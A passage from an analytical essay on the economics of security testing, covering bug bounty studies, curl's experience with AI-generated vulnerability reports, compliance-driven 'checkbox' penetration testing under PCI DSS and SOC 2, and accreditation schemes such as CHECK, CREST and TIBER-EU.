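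*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul et al., 2023) asked 159 hunters what mattered to them. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, and reputation was one of the least important. The worst problems were with communication, such as clients who did not respond or who disputed a finding. But *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022), which analyzed 14,371 hunters on HackerOne, found that more active hunters were more likely to link to their profiles on other sites, especially if some of their reports were public. Reputation may matter more to active hunters than the survey suggests, and they gain less of it when a client keeps a report secret.

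The same analysis found that the geographic distribution of HackerOne's hunters resembles that of online gig workers more than that of software developers. Ellis and Stevens also describe bounty hunting as gig work. It is piecework, with the client setting the rates and inspecting the reports. A platform can fairly answer that participation is voluntary, and that a good hunter with no degree in a low-wage country earns the same for a flaw as anyone else, which is a real advantage over the consultancies. But a hunter can still spend a month on a flaw and get no reply.

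### What the client gets for the money

Bug bounties have looked cheap compared with hiring staff. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that over three years, Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 bounties for Firefox. Each program cost about as much as employing one member of a browser's security team, who would probably have found far fewer vulnerabilities. Outsiders' reports accounted for roughly a quarter of the vulnerabilities fixed in each browser. *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (Walshe and Simpson, 2020) found that running a program on a bounty platform for a year cost less on average than hiring two more software engineers.

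These comparisons make bounties look slightly better than they are, because a salaried researcher does not send the company several wrong reports for each right one. Open Source Security (2025) reported that curl had paid $86,000 in rewards for 78 vulnerabilities. That is about $1,100 per vulnerability and $165 for each of the 520 reports. Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours apiece. That adds up to between 1.5 and 12 hours of skilled work per report, so at professional rates, reviewing the reports could easily have cost more than the rewards.

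Wang and colleagues give the best evidence on what a client gets by paying more. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 but didn't change the rewards for its least sensitive ones. The study compared the months before and after, using two other Google programs whose rewards stayed the same as controls. Google's own researchers did much of the work, using data that outsiders cannot check.

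Google received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of 37%, though the stricter statistical tests did not clearly show that higher rewards caused the increase. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptional increased much more, from 1.5 a month to 4.7, while the average reward for them rose by 157%. The elasticity of supply for these reports, the percentage change in supply divided by the percentage change in price, was 1.34. The elasticity was even higher for bugs in the most sensitive systems, but there were so few of these bugs that the estimate is very uncertain.

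For bugs rated high or critical, the elasticity was only 0.24. Google received 15.3 of them a month instead of 9.9, an increase of 55%, but the average reward more than tripled. Its monthly spending on these bugs rose from about $23,000 to about $116,000, so each additional one cost roughly $17,000. Google can afford that, but Larkfield could have bought most of another twelve-day penetration test for the same money.

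The higher rewards attracted a few very productive new hunters, though not more new hunters overall, and persuaded some existing hunters to look for harder flaws. This is encouraging because it means a client can counter the incentive to look for quick finds by paying more. But the study deliberately stopped at the end of 2024, before AI changed the cost of the work.

### When a report cost almost nothing to write

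If the reward in the hunter's calculation is curl's average of $1,100, a hunter who spends ten hours on a report, at $30 an hour, needs better than a one-in-four chance of payment to come out ahead. Someone who spends two dollars' worth of time asking a chatbot to find a vulnerability and submitting the answer needs only about a one-in-550 chance. That person can be wrong almost every time and still make a profit, because the maintainers do the work of checking the reports. The same calculation applies to companies that offer bounties for jailbreaks of AI models.

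Stenberg received one such report on December 28, 2023. It came from a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne, described a memory error in curl in good English, and proposed a fix. He read the code three times, found nothing, asked several questions and got nonsense back. He closed the report that afternoon. Bad reports had once been easy to spot, but this one took him much of a day.

By July 2025 curl was getting about two reports a week, and eight in the worst recent week. Around a fifth were obviously what Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, called AI "slop", meaning fluent reports about problems that did not exist. Only about 5% of the year's reports described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Excluding the obvious slop would raise that share to only about 6%, so it cannot account for all of the fall. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of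 the other reporters too, and wondered whether bug hunters had already found the easy flaws.

Stenberg tried several milder remedies before he stopped paying for reports. LWN reports that curl added a question asking whether the reporter had used AI, which three or four people answered honestly. Banning people did not work because they could open another account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Some readers suggested charging a fee and refunding it for good reports. Stenberg thought that collecting small payments from all over the world would be a burden, and that a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws.

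curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Over nearly seven years the program had found 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, most recently from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies support and HackerOne runs. curl also left HackerOne and asked people to report flaws on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A month later it went back to HackerOne, still without paying, because GitHub's reporting system lacked things the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports.

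Stenberg wrote in an April 2026 post on daniel.haxx.se that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, and more of the rest described real bugs.

The table shows curl's triage time per real vulnerability, calculated from his 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report.

| Period | Confirmed share of reports | Hours of triage per real vulnerability |
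|---|---|---|
| 2019 to about the start of 2024 | 15% (64 of 415) | 10 to 78 |
| 2025 | 5% | 30 to 240 |
| April 2026 | 15–16% | 10 to 77 |

On these figures, each real vulnerability took curl's maintainers three times as much work in 2025 as it had before, and by April 2026 the work per vulnerability was back to normal. But they had more to do overall than in 2025, with twice as many reports to read and about six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix and announce. The April figure for work per vulnerability is probably too low, since Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that better reports take longer to assess. By October he estimated that each one took hours to days.

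In May he wrote that more than one report was arriving each day and that his wife had started to worry about his hours. None of the flaws was terrible, and curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

### Money, models or the inbox?

Ending payments may not be the only reason curl stopped getting junk reports, because curl made another change at the same time in February, and AI models improved at about the same time.

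Curl received fewer reports in February. In his weekly email of February 12, 2026, Stenberg declined to say whether the end of payments or the move to GitHub had caused the drop, and some slop had already arrived in the new inbox. In March, curl went back to its old inbox but did not resume payments. If money had been the main reason people sent reports, the volume should have stayed low, but it rose to a record high. The move to GitHub may therefore have caused a good part of February's drop.

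The choice of platform does not explain why the reports improved, because curl was using HackerOne both in 2025, when they were terrible, and in April 2026, when they were good. Better models are the most likely cause. Friends at more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had noticed the same trend, which curl's decision to stop paying for reports can hardly have caused. This was an informal poll of people who follow him online, but the timing fits an improvement in models. He also points out, in *ignore the slop* (2026), that building a working demonstration of a flaw used to be the hard part of a report and now takes "a prompt or two".

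Payment probably still affects how many invalid reports a program receives. Google's open-source program kept paying, and in October 2026 it was overwhelmed by invalid reports, while Stenberg was saying that slop had practically disappeared from curl, which had stopped paying. The two programs may define an invalid report differently, though, and paying does not always attract a flood of reports. HackerOne told Stenberg that reports to other open-source programs that paid, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly during the year in which curl's rose sharply. Curl may have received more because it was more famous. Its experience would have been a cleaner test if it had stopped the payments and changed nothing else.

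curl did run one more, more or less by accident. It refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026 so that the maintainers could rest. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes people returning to features they had neglected, and no emergencies. They expected a pile of saved-up reports in August. Stenberg's email of August 8, 2026 counted seven in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability. By late October, another weekly email described about ten new reports a day. Volume can evidently rise or fall a great deal while the reward stays at zero.

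### Who pays for the reading?

The platforms are also receiving more reports. HackerOne (2026) announced in April that submissions had grown by 76% in a year, reaching a record in March, and that the share it confirmed as exploitable had stayed at about 25%. The third quarter set another record, 22% above the second, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). Bugcrowd's founder told TechCrunch in July 2025 that submissions there were up by about 500 a week, but that slop had not yet increased much.

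The 25% rate held steady while submissions grew by 76%, so the number of bad reports that somebody has to reject also grew by 76%. HackerOne published the figure while launching a product that rejects bad reports. HackenProof, a smaller platform, now handles 70% of its submissions without a human and hopes to reach 85% by the end of 2026. Automated filtering may be the only affordable way to handle the volume. But a hunter's income can then depend on one AI model's assessment of a report that another model helped to write, so hunters will need some way to appeal to a person.

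In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete*, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague (2026), argues that the platforms' human hunters have become more valuable, because if everybody searches with the same few models, everybody has the same blind spots. Sprague has a commercial interest in this claim, since HackerOne sells access to human hunters, but curl's experience partly supports it. Stenberg keeps receiving detailed duplicates from people who seem to have run the same tools. AI reduces the work of finding a flaw but also the chance of being first to report it, which ought to push serious hunters toward flaws that the models miss. At curl, however, Stenberg says that every one of the hundreds of reports from the months before October involved AI somehow, so any human contribution there lies in how people use the models.

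Some clients have stopped waiting for the platforms to solve this. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private program in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google went further in October and stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products. The pause lasts until the end of the year, according to BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*, and Google expects to say more in early 2027. The company had warned in March about reports of invented and trivial bugs, in a year when it was also praising AI for finding flaws (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). If Google cannot keep up with the reports, a small client is unlikely to manage alone.

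The Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions in March 2026. It had paid hunters more than $1.5 million since 2012. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, 80% of its money went to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne said AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, which seems right. The split made sense when finding flaws took more work than fixing them, but a fund that wants safer software in 2026 would do better to pay maintainers.

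Stenberg's slides include an extreme example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reading them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting repairs. The company has an interest in making scans look troublesome, and half an hour is a guess, but curl's own estimates are higher.

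Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, so most reports no longer pass through a private stage. Stenberg admits that attackers will have slightly longer to use these flaws, but says he saw no way to avoid it. Unlike Bugtraq's members, who published flaws to force vendors to act, curl's maintainers make them public because they need help. They seem to be getting it. In an email of November 21, 2026, Stenberg reported that more than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a record.

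Some reports now come from automated services instead of bounty hunters. In early November, curl received a single email listing 45 vulnerabilities from a free scanning service that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs for open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The last one had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The 11% confirmation rate was below the year's average, though curl had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Nobody asked for a bounty, but the maintainers still spent days reading the findings. On December 5, with 19 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that the service had sent 25 more findings, which the team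 would look at after the release.

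## How compliance rules turned penetration testing into a checkbox purchase

Many buyers of penetration tests, unlike companies that run bug bounties, would rather not hear about their flaws. They only need a report to show to a bank, an auditor or a customer. Rules that require testing have brought many such buyers into the market. The best example is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers every company that accepts card payments, including Larkfield.

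### What the card companies require

The first version, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), covered penetration testing in a single sentence. Companies had to test their networks and applications at least once a year and after any significant change. They also had to run vulnerability scans every quarter, using a vendor approved by the card industry for scans from outside the network. Visa did not require penetration testers to be approved, although the quality of a penetration test depends much more on who does it than the quality of a scan does.

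The US Department of Defense had set a stricter rule in 1983 in the Orange Book, its manual for evaluating secure computers. According to Braue (2025), in *The History Of Ethical Hacking And Penetration Testing*, the rule required at least 20 hours of work by a team that included at least two computer science graduates. Twenty hours is not long, but a seller could not have met the requirement by just running a quick scan.

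PCI DSS is a condition of taking card payments, not a law. Cobalt's *PCI DSS Infosheet*, a leaflet from a company that sells penetration tests, mentions penalties for non-compliance of up to $100,000 a month or the loss of card processing. Larkfield sells its medicines online, so it could hardly survive without card payments.

In 2006 Visa and four other card companies founded a council to manage the standard. The council's short *Information Supplement* (2008) explained what counted as a penetration test. Testers had to try to exploit the flaws they found, which a scan does not do. A company could use its own employees if they were experienced testers and did not run the systems they were testing, so a firewall administrator could not test the firewall. The council set no requirements for the report. It also declined to define a "significant" change, because that depended too much on the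 company's network.

The requirement has grown since then. Many companies separate the systems that handle card data from the rest of their network so that fewer systems fall under the standard. Version 3.0, which the council announced in *PCI Council Publishes PCI DSS and PA-DSS Version 3.0* (2013), required them to test whether that separation worked and to have a written method for penetration testing. Since February 2018, companies that handle card data on behalf of others have had to test the separation every six months, according to the council's *How does PCI DSS Requirement 11.3.4.1 impact timing of penetration tests*.

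The current version of the council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* is 4.0.1 (2024). In June 2026 the council issued a *Request for Comments* on it and began work on the next version. The table shows what version 4.0.1 settles for Larkfield and what it leaves open.

| | What the rule requires | What Larkfield decides |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once every 12 months and after any significant change | Which changes count as significant |
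| Scope | All of the perimeter around the card systems, plus critical systems, from inside and outside the network | How much of its network to separate from the card systems |
| Tester | A qualified employee or outsider who is independent of the people running the systems | Whom to hire, and how to judge their skill |
| Depth | An accepted method that covers both networks and applications | How many days to pay for |
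| Repairs | Correction of exploitable flaws, then a repeat test | How serious each flaw is, and so how urgently to fix it |

Larkfield could follow all of this and still learn little about how well its most sensitive data is protected. It could put card payments on a separate network, show that the separation works, and leave the prescription database out of the test. This suits the card companies, which wrote the rule to protect card numbers. But Larkfield's customers would probably mind more if their prescriptions leaked, because the bank can replace a card within a week.

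PCI SSC tells companies that fail a scan to fix the flaws and scan again until they pass, but penetration tests have no pass mark. In guidance printed beside the rule, the council warns that a test that finds nothing usually reflects badly on the tester, and that testing only the flaws a scan found is not enough. But the assessor who checks Larkfield's compliance does not repeat the test and instead reads its scope and results and interviews the staff.

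GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing – What's New in the PCI DSS v4.0*, a seller's page, describes assessors asking about a tester's certificates, experience, methods and tools, and then trying to gauge how much the tester understands. A good assessor can reject an obvious amateur this way, but it is much harder to tell from a report whether a competent tester spent three days on the job or fifteen.

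### Other people who want to see a report

If Larkfield sells to hospitals, it will face similar demands from its customers. Large buyers often send suppliers a questionnaire that asks, among other things, when they last had a penetration test. Insurers also ask about security before covering a company against cyberattacks. Both buyers and insurers can check that a test took place more easily than they can check what the testers did.

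Many customers ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant describes a company's security controls and gives an opinion on them. In the more demanding kind, the accountant examines whether the controls worked over six to twelve months. Underhill (2026) reports in *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* that large companies increasingly rely on these audits when choosing suppliers. Clarence Chio, chief executive of the software vendor Coverbase, says that once customers have the report, they usually relax and look no further.

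Sellers disagree about whether SOC 2 requires a penetration test. 7ASecurity's *SOC 2 Compliance* (2026) says that auditors require an independent one. Security Arsenal's *PCI DSS penetration testing requirements (Requirement 11.4)* contrasts SOC 2 with PCI DSS, the payment card standard, which explicitly requires a test. Both companies sell tests, so Security Arsenal's version is more believable because it gives customers less reason to buy one. A supplier may still prefer paying for a test to arguing with its auditor.

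7ASecurity's *Pentest Evidence Checklist* (2026) explains how to prepare the paperwork auditors want: a signed agreement, a clear scope, a detailed method, proof that the testers could exploit what they found, and a letter confirming the retest. According to the checklist, auditors reject raw scanner output, which is good news if true. But only the proof of exploitation is hard to produce without some skill. The other four items describe the work or make promises about it, and a seller can write them as easily for a weak test as for a strong one.

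SOC 2 reports may also involve little real checking. In March 2026 an anonymous blogger, deepdelver, accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these reports, of fraud. The blogger alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company made up evidence and wrote the conclusions for audit firms that approved them without checking. Delve disputes this and says the reports resembled each other because the industry uses standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

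The blogger also claimed that when Delve realized the customer might go elsewhere, it cut its price to $6,000 and offered to include a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. A commenter in Hacker News' *Delve* pointed out that this came to $30 an hour for the test, even if everything else was free. Two hundred hours is 25 working days, which would cost £30,000 at the £1,200 day rate on the British price list. The account comes from one anonymous writer with a grievance, but Delve's competitors were under the same pressure. Another commenter had seen other companies approve ready-made documents about themselves without changing them. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, warned company directors about "audit mills" that sell cheap and easy assurance.

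### How the days disappear

The best evidence on how companies buy tests comes from Britain. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016), a study done in partnership with the British Standards Institution, draws on interviews with 32 people who sold tests, 15 who bought them, and seven from government and industry bodies. Most of what follows is therefore what people in the trade said about it, and sellers in particular had reasons to blame their customers or each other.

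Suppose Larkfield's sales manager needs a test report by the end of the quarter to win a hospital contract. The easiest way to avoid bad news is to narrow the scope of the test. British public bodies that needed a test before they could use a government network told Knowles and colleagues that their peers did this deliberately, because the scheme punished organisations for whatever the testers found. Two testing firms had heard the same. One client wanted a wide scope because a single large test cost less than a required test and a separate voluntary one, but it too would have looked worse than its peers if a wider test had found more flaws.

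Larkfield then asks for quotes. The sellers complained that clients chose mainly on price, and one said that clients were "just looking for a tick in the box". The clients complained in turn that they could not tell the sellers apart, even when the sellers held an official accreditation. One client said that a buyer almost needed to be an expert to hire an expert. Choosing the cheaper of two proposals is reasonable if both promise the same thing in the same language.

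A seller can lower the price only by accepting less profit or by using less of skilled testers' time. Some sellers told the interviewers that their tests were now too short to check that an attack was safe before trying it on a client's system. Many did not exploit flaws unless the client asked, and one explained that most clients disliked exploitation. Exploitation can crash a live system, so this caution partly reflects a more professional trade. Ten years earlier, by some accounts, testers had launched attacks in bulk without fully knowing what was in them. But a tester who never exploits anything is doing something close to a scan, and will not discover that three minor flaws together let an attacker in.

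Buyers and sellers both told the interviewers about companies that sold vulnerability assessments as penetration tests. One client described the reports as often "basically a Nessus output in PDF format", Nessus being a popular scanner. Scambray argues that large systems need automation and that it can sometimes match manual work. Selling a scan becomes a problem when the client, or whoever reads the client's report, wrongly believes that a person looked for the flaws a scanner cannot detect.

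Reports seldom helped clients judge the work. Only nine of the 32 sellers said they gave clients a way to reproduce a flaw, such as a single command. Without one, most clients had to pay for a retest to find out whether their fix had worked. One seller called leaving out the means of reproducing a flaw a "business decision". Clients often fixed the specific flaw in the report but not its cause, so similar flaws turned up in the next yearly test.

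Brundage and colleagues worry that audits of AI companies could also become a checkbox exercise. They propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.

### Lemons, and goods that nobody can judge

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explains why bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth £10,000 and the other half are lemons worth £4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about £7,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so most of the cars left on the market are lemons. Once buyers learn this, they offer even less.

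A company may never discover whether its penetration test was any good, whereas a car buyer finds out about the car within a few months. If the testers find nothing and nobody breaks in, the system might be secure, or attackers might not have tried. If somebody does break in, the flaw may have been new or outside the test's scope. Economists call such a service a credence good because the buyer has to take its quality on trust even after using it. Car repairs are a common example, since few drivers can tell whether the old part needed replacing. Careful penetration testers therefore struggle to build a reputation on satisfied clients, because careless testers' clients are usually satisfied too.

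Checkbox buying adds a different problem, because Larkfield may know that it is buying a scan and not mind. It is the hospital that, like the car buyer, can't judge the quality of what was bought.

Suppose that Larkfield has one serious flaw, with a 5% chance that somebody will exploit it this year. A break-in would cost Larkfield £400,000 and its customers £600,000. One seller charges £30,000 for a proper test with a 70% chance of finding the flaw. Another charges £5,000 for a "penetration test" that is really a scan, with a 10% chance of finding it. Larkfield will repair the flaw if it learns about it. The hospital and the card companies accept either report. The figures are invented.

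| | £5,000 scan | £30,000 test |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's expected loss from a break-in | £18,000 | £6,000 |
| Customers' expected loss | £27,000 | £9,000 |
| Larkfield's total cost, including the price | £23,000 | £36,000 |
| Everyone's total cost, including the price | £50,000 | £45,000 |

The proper test is better for everyone taken together, by £5,000. But Larkfield saves £13,000 by choosing the scan, because most of the loss from a break-in falls on other people. In general, Larkfield will buy the better test only if

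extra chance of finding the flaw × chance of a break-in × Larkfield's own loss > difference in price

Here the left side is 0.6 × 0.05 × £400,000, or £12,000, and the right side is £25,000.

Larkfield would buy the proper test if its own loss from a break-in exceeded about £833,000, which it might if customers could easily sue or a regulator could fine it. It would also buy the test if the hospital refused to accept the scan, or if an insurer took more than £13,000 off the premium of a company that had the proper test. Otherwise the price of the test would have to fall below £17,000, perhaps because software had taken over some of the skilled work.

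All of this assumes that Larkfield can recognize a proper test. Suppose Larkfield would bear the whole £1 million, and so has every reason to care, but half of the sellers who charge £30,000 secretly deliver a scan. Paying more then raises the chance of finding the flaw by only 30 percentage points on average. That is worth £15,000 to Larkfield, which is still less than the extra £25,000. Paying the higher price would be worthwhile only if more than five in six of the expensive sellers were honest.

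The two problems need different remedies. Accreditation and clearer definitions help a buyer who wants a good test but can't identify one. They do little for a buyer who wants a bad one. A stricter hospital or a larger fine gives that buyer a reason to get a good test, but the buyer will then have trouble finding an honest seller.

### How good are the tests that companies buy?

Knowles and colleagues searched the academic literature and found no study that had measured how effective penetration tests were in practice. In their own interviews, they asked sellers and clients for opinions. Some sellers called other sellers' reports "Shocking" or "Appalling", though they were happy with their own. Clients' opinions ranged from "Very impressed" to "atrocious".

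Smaller clients thought most highly of the reports. Larger clients, who usually had more technical staff, saw more variation in quality. This may be because buyers cannot judge a test without expertise. Or small clients may have had simpler systems, or received more attention from small testing firms, some of which insisted on meeting clients in person to stand out from "faceless" rivals. The interviews are also a decade old and mostly about Britain, which many interviewees believed had better testers than other countries.

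Most figures on spending come from people who sell tests. Braue's article, sponsored by the testing company Horizon3.ai, cites a survey in which companies spent an average of $164,400 on penetration testing, supposedly 13% of their yearly IT budgets. That would make the average IT budget less than $1.3 million, which seems low for large companies, so the percentage may refer to security budgets. Either way, the average is far more than a token test costs, but a few large purchases could have raised it while most companies spent little. The survey also did not measure what the tests found.

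The same survey found that 73% of the companies changed their systems at least once a quarter, but only 40% tested them that often. Braue presents this as a gap that needs filling, and his sponsor sells automated tests to fill it. Still, the finding fits a weakness in the card standard. Companies must retest after a significant change, but they usually make the first judgment about which changes are significant.

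Some companies did not meet the minimum. In 2015 the PCI Security Standards Council published longer guidance on penetration tests, with case studies and advice on writing reports. The council cited research by Verizon, which also sold security assessments. Verizon had found that security testing was the only area of the standard where compliance was falling.

IAPP's *The Impact of New Payment Card Industry Standards on Business* acknowledges that companies with certificates have also suffered break-ins. The best-known is the American retailer Target, whose chief executive said it received its PCI DSS certification in September 2013. By the end of that year, intruders had stolen about 40 million card numbers. The theft is weak evidence against penetration testing, because testing was only one of many requirements for the certificate and a company can make a mistake after it passes. To find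 out whether testing helps, somebody would have to compare break-in rates at similar companies that had deep tests, shallow tests or none.

Lawsuits could make assessors more careful, but they have not clearly done so. Two banks sued Target and Trustwave, a security firm they accused of missing Target's weaknesses. They soon withdrew the case, so the court never decided what a security firm owes to banks that did not hire it. After the accusations against Delve, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that the companies that had relied on flawed certificates might be liable. If so, an assessor's customers could bear the consequences of the worthless document it sold them.

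### Would companies have tested anything without the rules?

Many companies probably would not have bought a penetration test without a rule requiring one. The vendors who lost their free bug reports in 2009 did not miss them, and a company that has never had a penetration test is unlikely to miss it either. In the worked example, the scan reduces Larkfield's own expected loss by only £2,000, so Larkfield would not pay £5,000 for it without a rule. The scan reduces everyone's combined losses by £5,000, which just covers its price. A real scan would reduce losses somewhat more, because it also finds well-known flaws elsewhere in the system, which many attackers look for first.

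Rules also gave the trade the steady income it needed to train people. @stake's first clients did not want anyone to know that they had hired hackers. By 2016, Knowles and colleagues wrote that tests were no longer just for organizations willing to do more than was required, and were rapidly becoming mandatory under many standards. In interviews, they heard that smaller organizations had learned a good deal about testing from periodic audits over the previous three to five years. *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, an earlier report on the same interviews, found that most interviewees thought the industry's own schemes had made British testing firms more professional. Some of those interviewees ran the schemes or had paid to join them, but others were clients.

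The average test could have become worse even if no company's testing did. Suppose ten companies each voluntarily buy a 25-day test. A new rule then forces another 90 companies to test, and each buys the cheapest test available, which lasts four days. The average test shrinks from 25 days to about six, and an experienced tester would be right to say that most of the work is now shallow. But testers now spend 610 days looking for flaws, up from 250, and the first ten companies are no worse off.

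Whether the rules did harm depends on whether companies like those ten kept buying the longer test or cut back when they saw competitors winning the same contracts with a four-day one. The best evidence that some buyers cut back comes from the British public bodies, which reportedly narrowed their tests because of the scheme that required them. This evidence is a few people's account of their peers, in one scheme that was unusually hard on anyone who reported a flaw. PCI DSS as written is more forgiving, because a company can find flaws, fix them and still comply.

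Nobody interviewed the same companies before the rules were introduced, so the interviews cannot show how many cut back on testing. The card companies are probably in the best position to find out, because they learn about thefts of card data and could ask the affected companies how many days of testing they had paid for.

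## Accreditation and threat-led tests as remedies for shallow testing

Buyers who can't tell a good penetration tester from a bad one can rely on someone else to examine the testers. In the earlier example, suppose accreditation raised the share of expensive sellers who are honest from half to nine in ten. The £30,000 test would then be worth buying for a company that bore the whole loss from a break-in. But Larkfield bears less than half of the loss, so it would still choose the scan. Someone would have to require Larkfield to buy the deeper test, as financial regulators now do with large banks.

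### Examining the testers

The British government created CHECK to approve firms that test its sensitive systems. Under an older version of the rules, NCSC's *CHECK Service Provision Guidelines*, a firm qualified once one staff member became a team leader. The exams, called Assault Courses, covered Unix, Windows NT, firewalls, network protocols and testing tools. Testers had to retake the course every three years and should not have expected it to change much, according to *Communication–Electronics Security Group CHECK*, a section of the handbook *Unauthorised Access*.

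NCSC's current *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to hold a security clearance and a professional title, and team leaders to hold a higher title. The Cyber Scheme, which runs one of the exams, says in its leaflet *Becoming a CHECK Provider* (2025) that a new firm must also submit two recent test reports by a proposed team leader.

CHECK firms must also agree a realistic amount of time for the test with the customer. If the customer insists on a test that the firm knows won't help, the firm must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report, along with any other restrictions the customer imposed. This makes it harder to hide the kind of deliberately narrow scope that British public bodies described.

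According to NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), the NCSC receives a copy of every report on systems classified below SECRET. It samples the reports to check the firms' work. It might therefore catch a firm that passed off scanner output as a test, even if the client, like many ordinary clients, could not tell the difference.

But the NCSC does not tell customers how many days to buy. It strongly encourages them not to treat the test as a "tick-box exercise", while admitting that this is not strictly part of the standard. It also keeps its assessments of individual firms confidential, so a customer choosing between two CHECK firms can't see which does better work.

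Cradduck (2025), whose employer sells CHECK tests, writes in *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* that CHECK is mandatory for government and public-sector systems with classified data. But according to the older handbook, departments were supposed to use CHECK firms and the agency had no power to insist, so they used whomever they liked. Larkfield could pay for a CHECK test, but nobody would require it to.

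Private buyers are more likely to come across CREST, which *A Brief History of Penetration Testing* dates to 2006. CREST accredits firms and examines individuals. Two of its exams, one on networks and one on web applications, count toward the title that a CHECK team leader needs. CREST says that a pass "merely demonstrates technical competence". Companies need CREST accreditation only if a client or regulator demands it.

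Many testers hold the OSCP, a certificate from the training company OffSec. Candidates get almost a full day to break into several practice machines, and another day to write a report on how they did it. No general rule requires the OSCP, but employers and clients often ask for it. It is better evidence of skill than a multiple-choice exam because candidates must break into something to pass. But candidates know to keep looking because the examiners have planted flaws, whereas a tester who has found nothing on Larkfield's website after three days doesn't know whether there is anything left to find. Certification also doesn't give a tester more time when a test is limited to four days.

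### The leaked exam notes

In August 2020, hundreds of files from NCC Group, the large testing firm where Scambray worked, appeared online. Some concerned the two CREST exams for senior testers. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* quoted one file's offer of a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time". CREST first said the leak did not affect its current exams, then appointed an independent investigator.

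The investigator reviewed about 400 files and found a problem with 25, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reported that CREST declared NCC Group "vicariously responsible" for the employees involved. CREST also made the firm improve its security and procedures. According to NCC Group (2021), the investigator found that a small number of employees had broken CREST's code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements between about 2012 and 2014, but found no evidence that the firm had known about or approved of this, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

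That last finding is hard to reconcile with a file that came with a promise of a pass at the first attempt. It could still be right, because the copy may have been poor or nobody may have used it. Outsiders can't tell, because CREST would not publish the full report. CREST said it had promised confidentiality to the people who gave evidence, according to The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). CREST was nominated for "Most Epic Fail" at the Pwnie Awards, the security trade's joke prizes.

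The affair is a worrying example of how an accreditation body handles misconduct, though it is weak evidence of how many accredited testers were incompetent. CREST had to discipline one of the large firms whose membership it depends on, and then asked everyone else to trust the result. Protecting witnesses was a fair reason to withhold names, but perhaps not the whole report. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation program for AI auditors too, and a separate body to oversee them.

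### A threat-led test from start to finish

A threat-led penetration test is a long test on live systems that imitates the attackers most likely to target the organization. UK regulators have used one called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. Its European counterpart is TIBER-EU, which financial firms have used voluntarily since 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for major financial firms. The detailed rules, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*, follow TIBER-EU closely.

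Suppose Larkfield's bank is large enough to need a test. The European Central Bank (ECB) runs the tests of the banks it supervises directly, according to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). The ECB considers the bank's size, how closely other firms depend on it and how easily another bank could replace it, and then notifies the bank that it is due for a test.

The bank appoints a small control team to manage the test under a code name. The people who defend its systems, known as the blue team, must not find out about the test, because they would be more alert than usual. Within six months of the notification, the bank submits a scope that lists the important functions the testers will attack. The bank's directors approve the scope, and then the authority does. The bank could propose leaving out its payment system, but the authority could refuse.

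The bank hires the testers itself. They must supply references from five earlier assignments, and the team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. If the authority thinks the testers don't meet these requirements, the bank cannot sign the contract.

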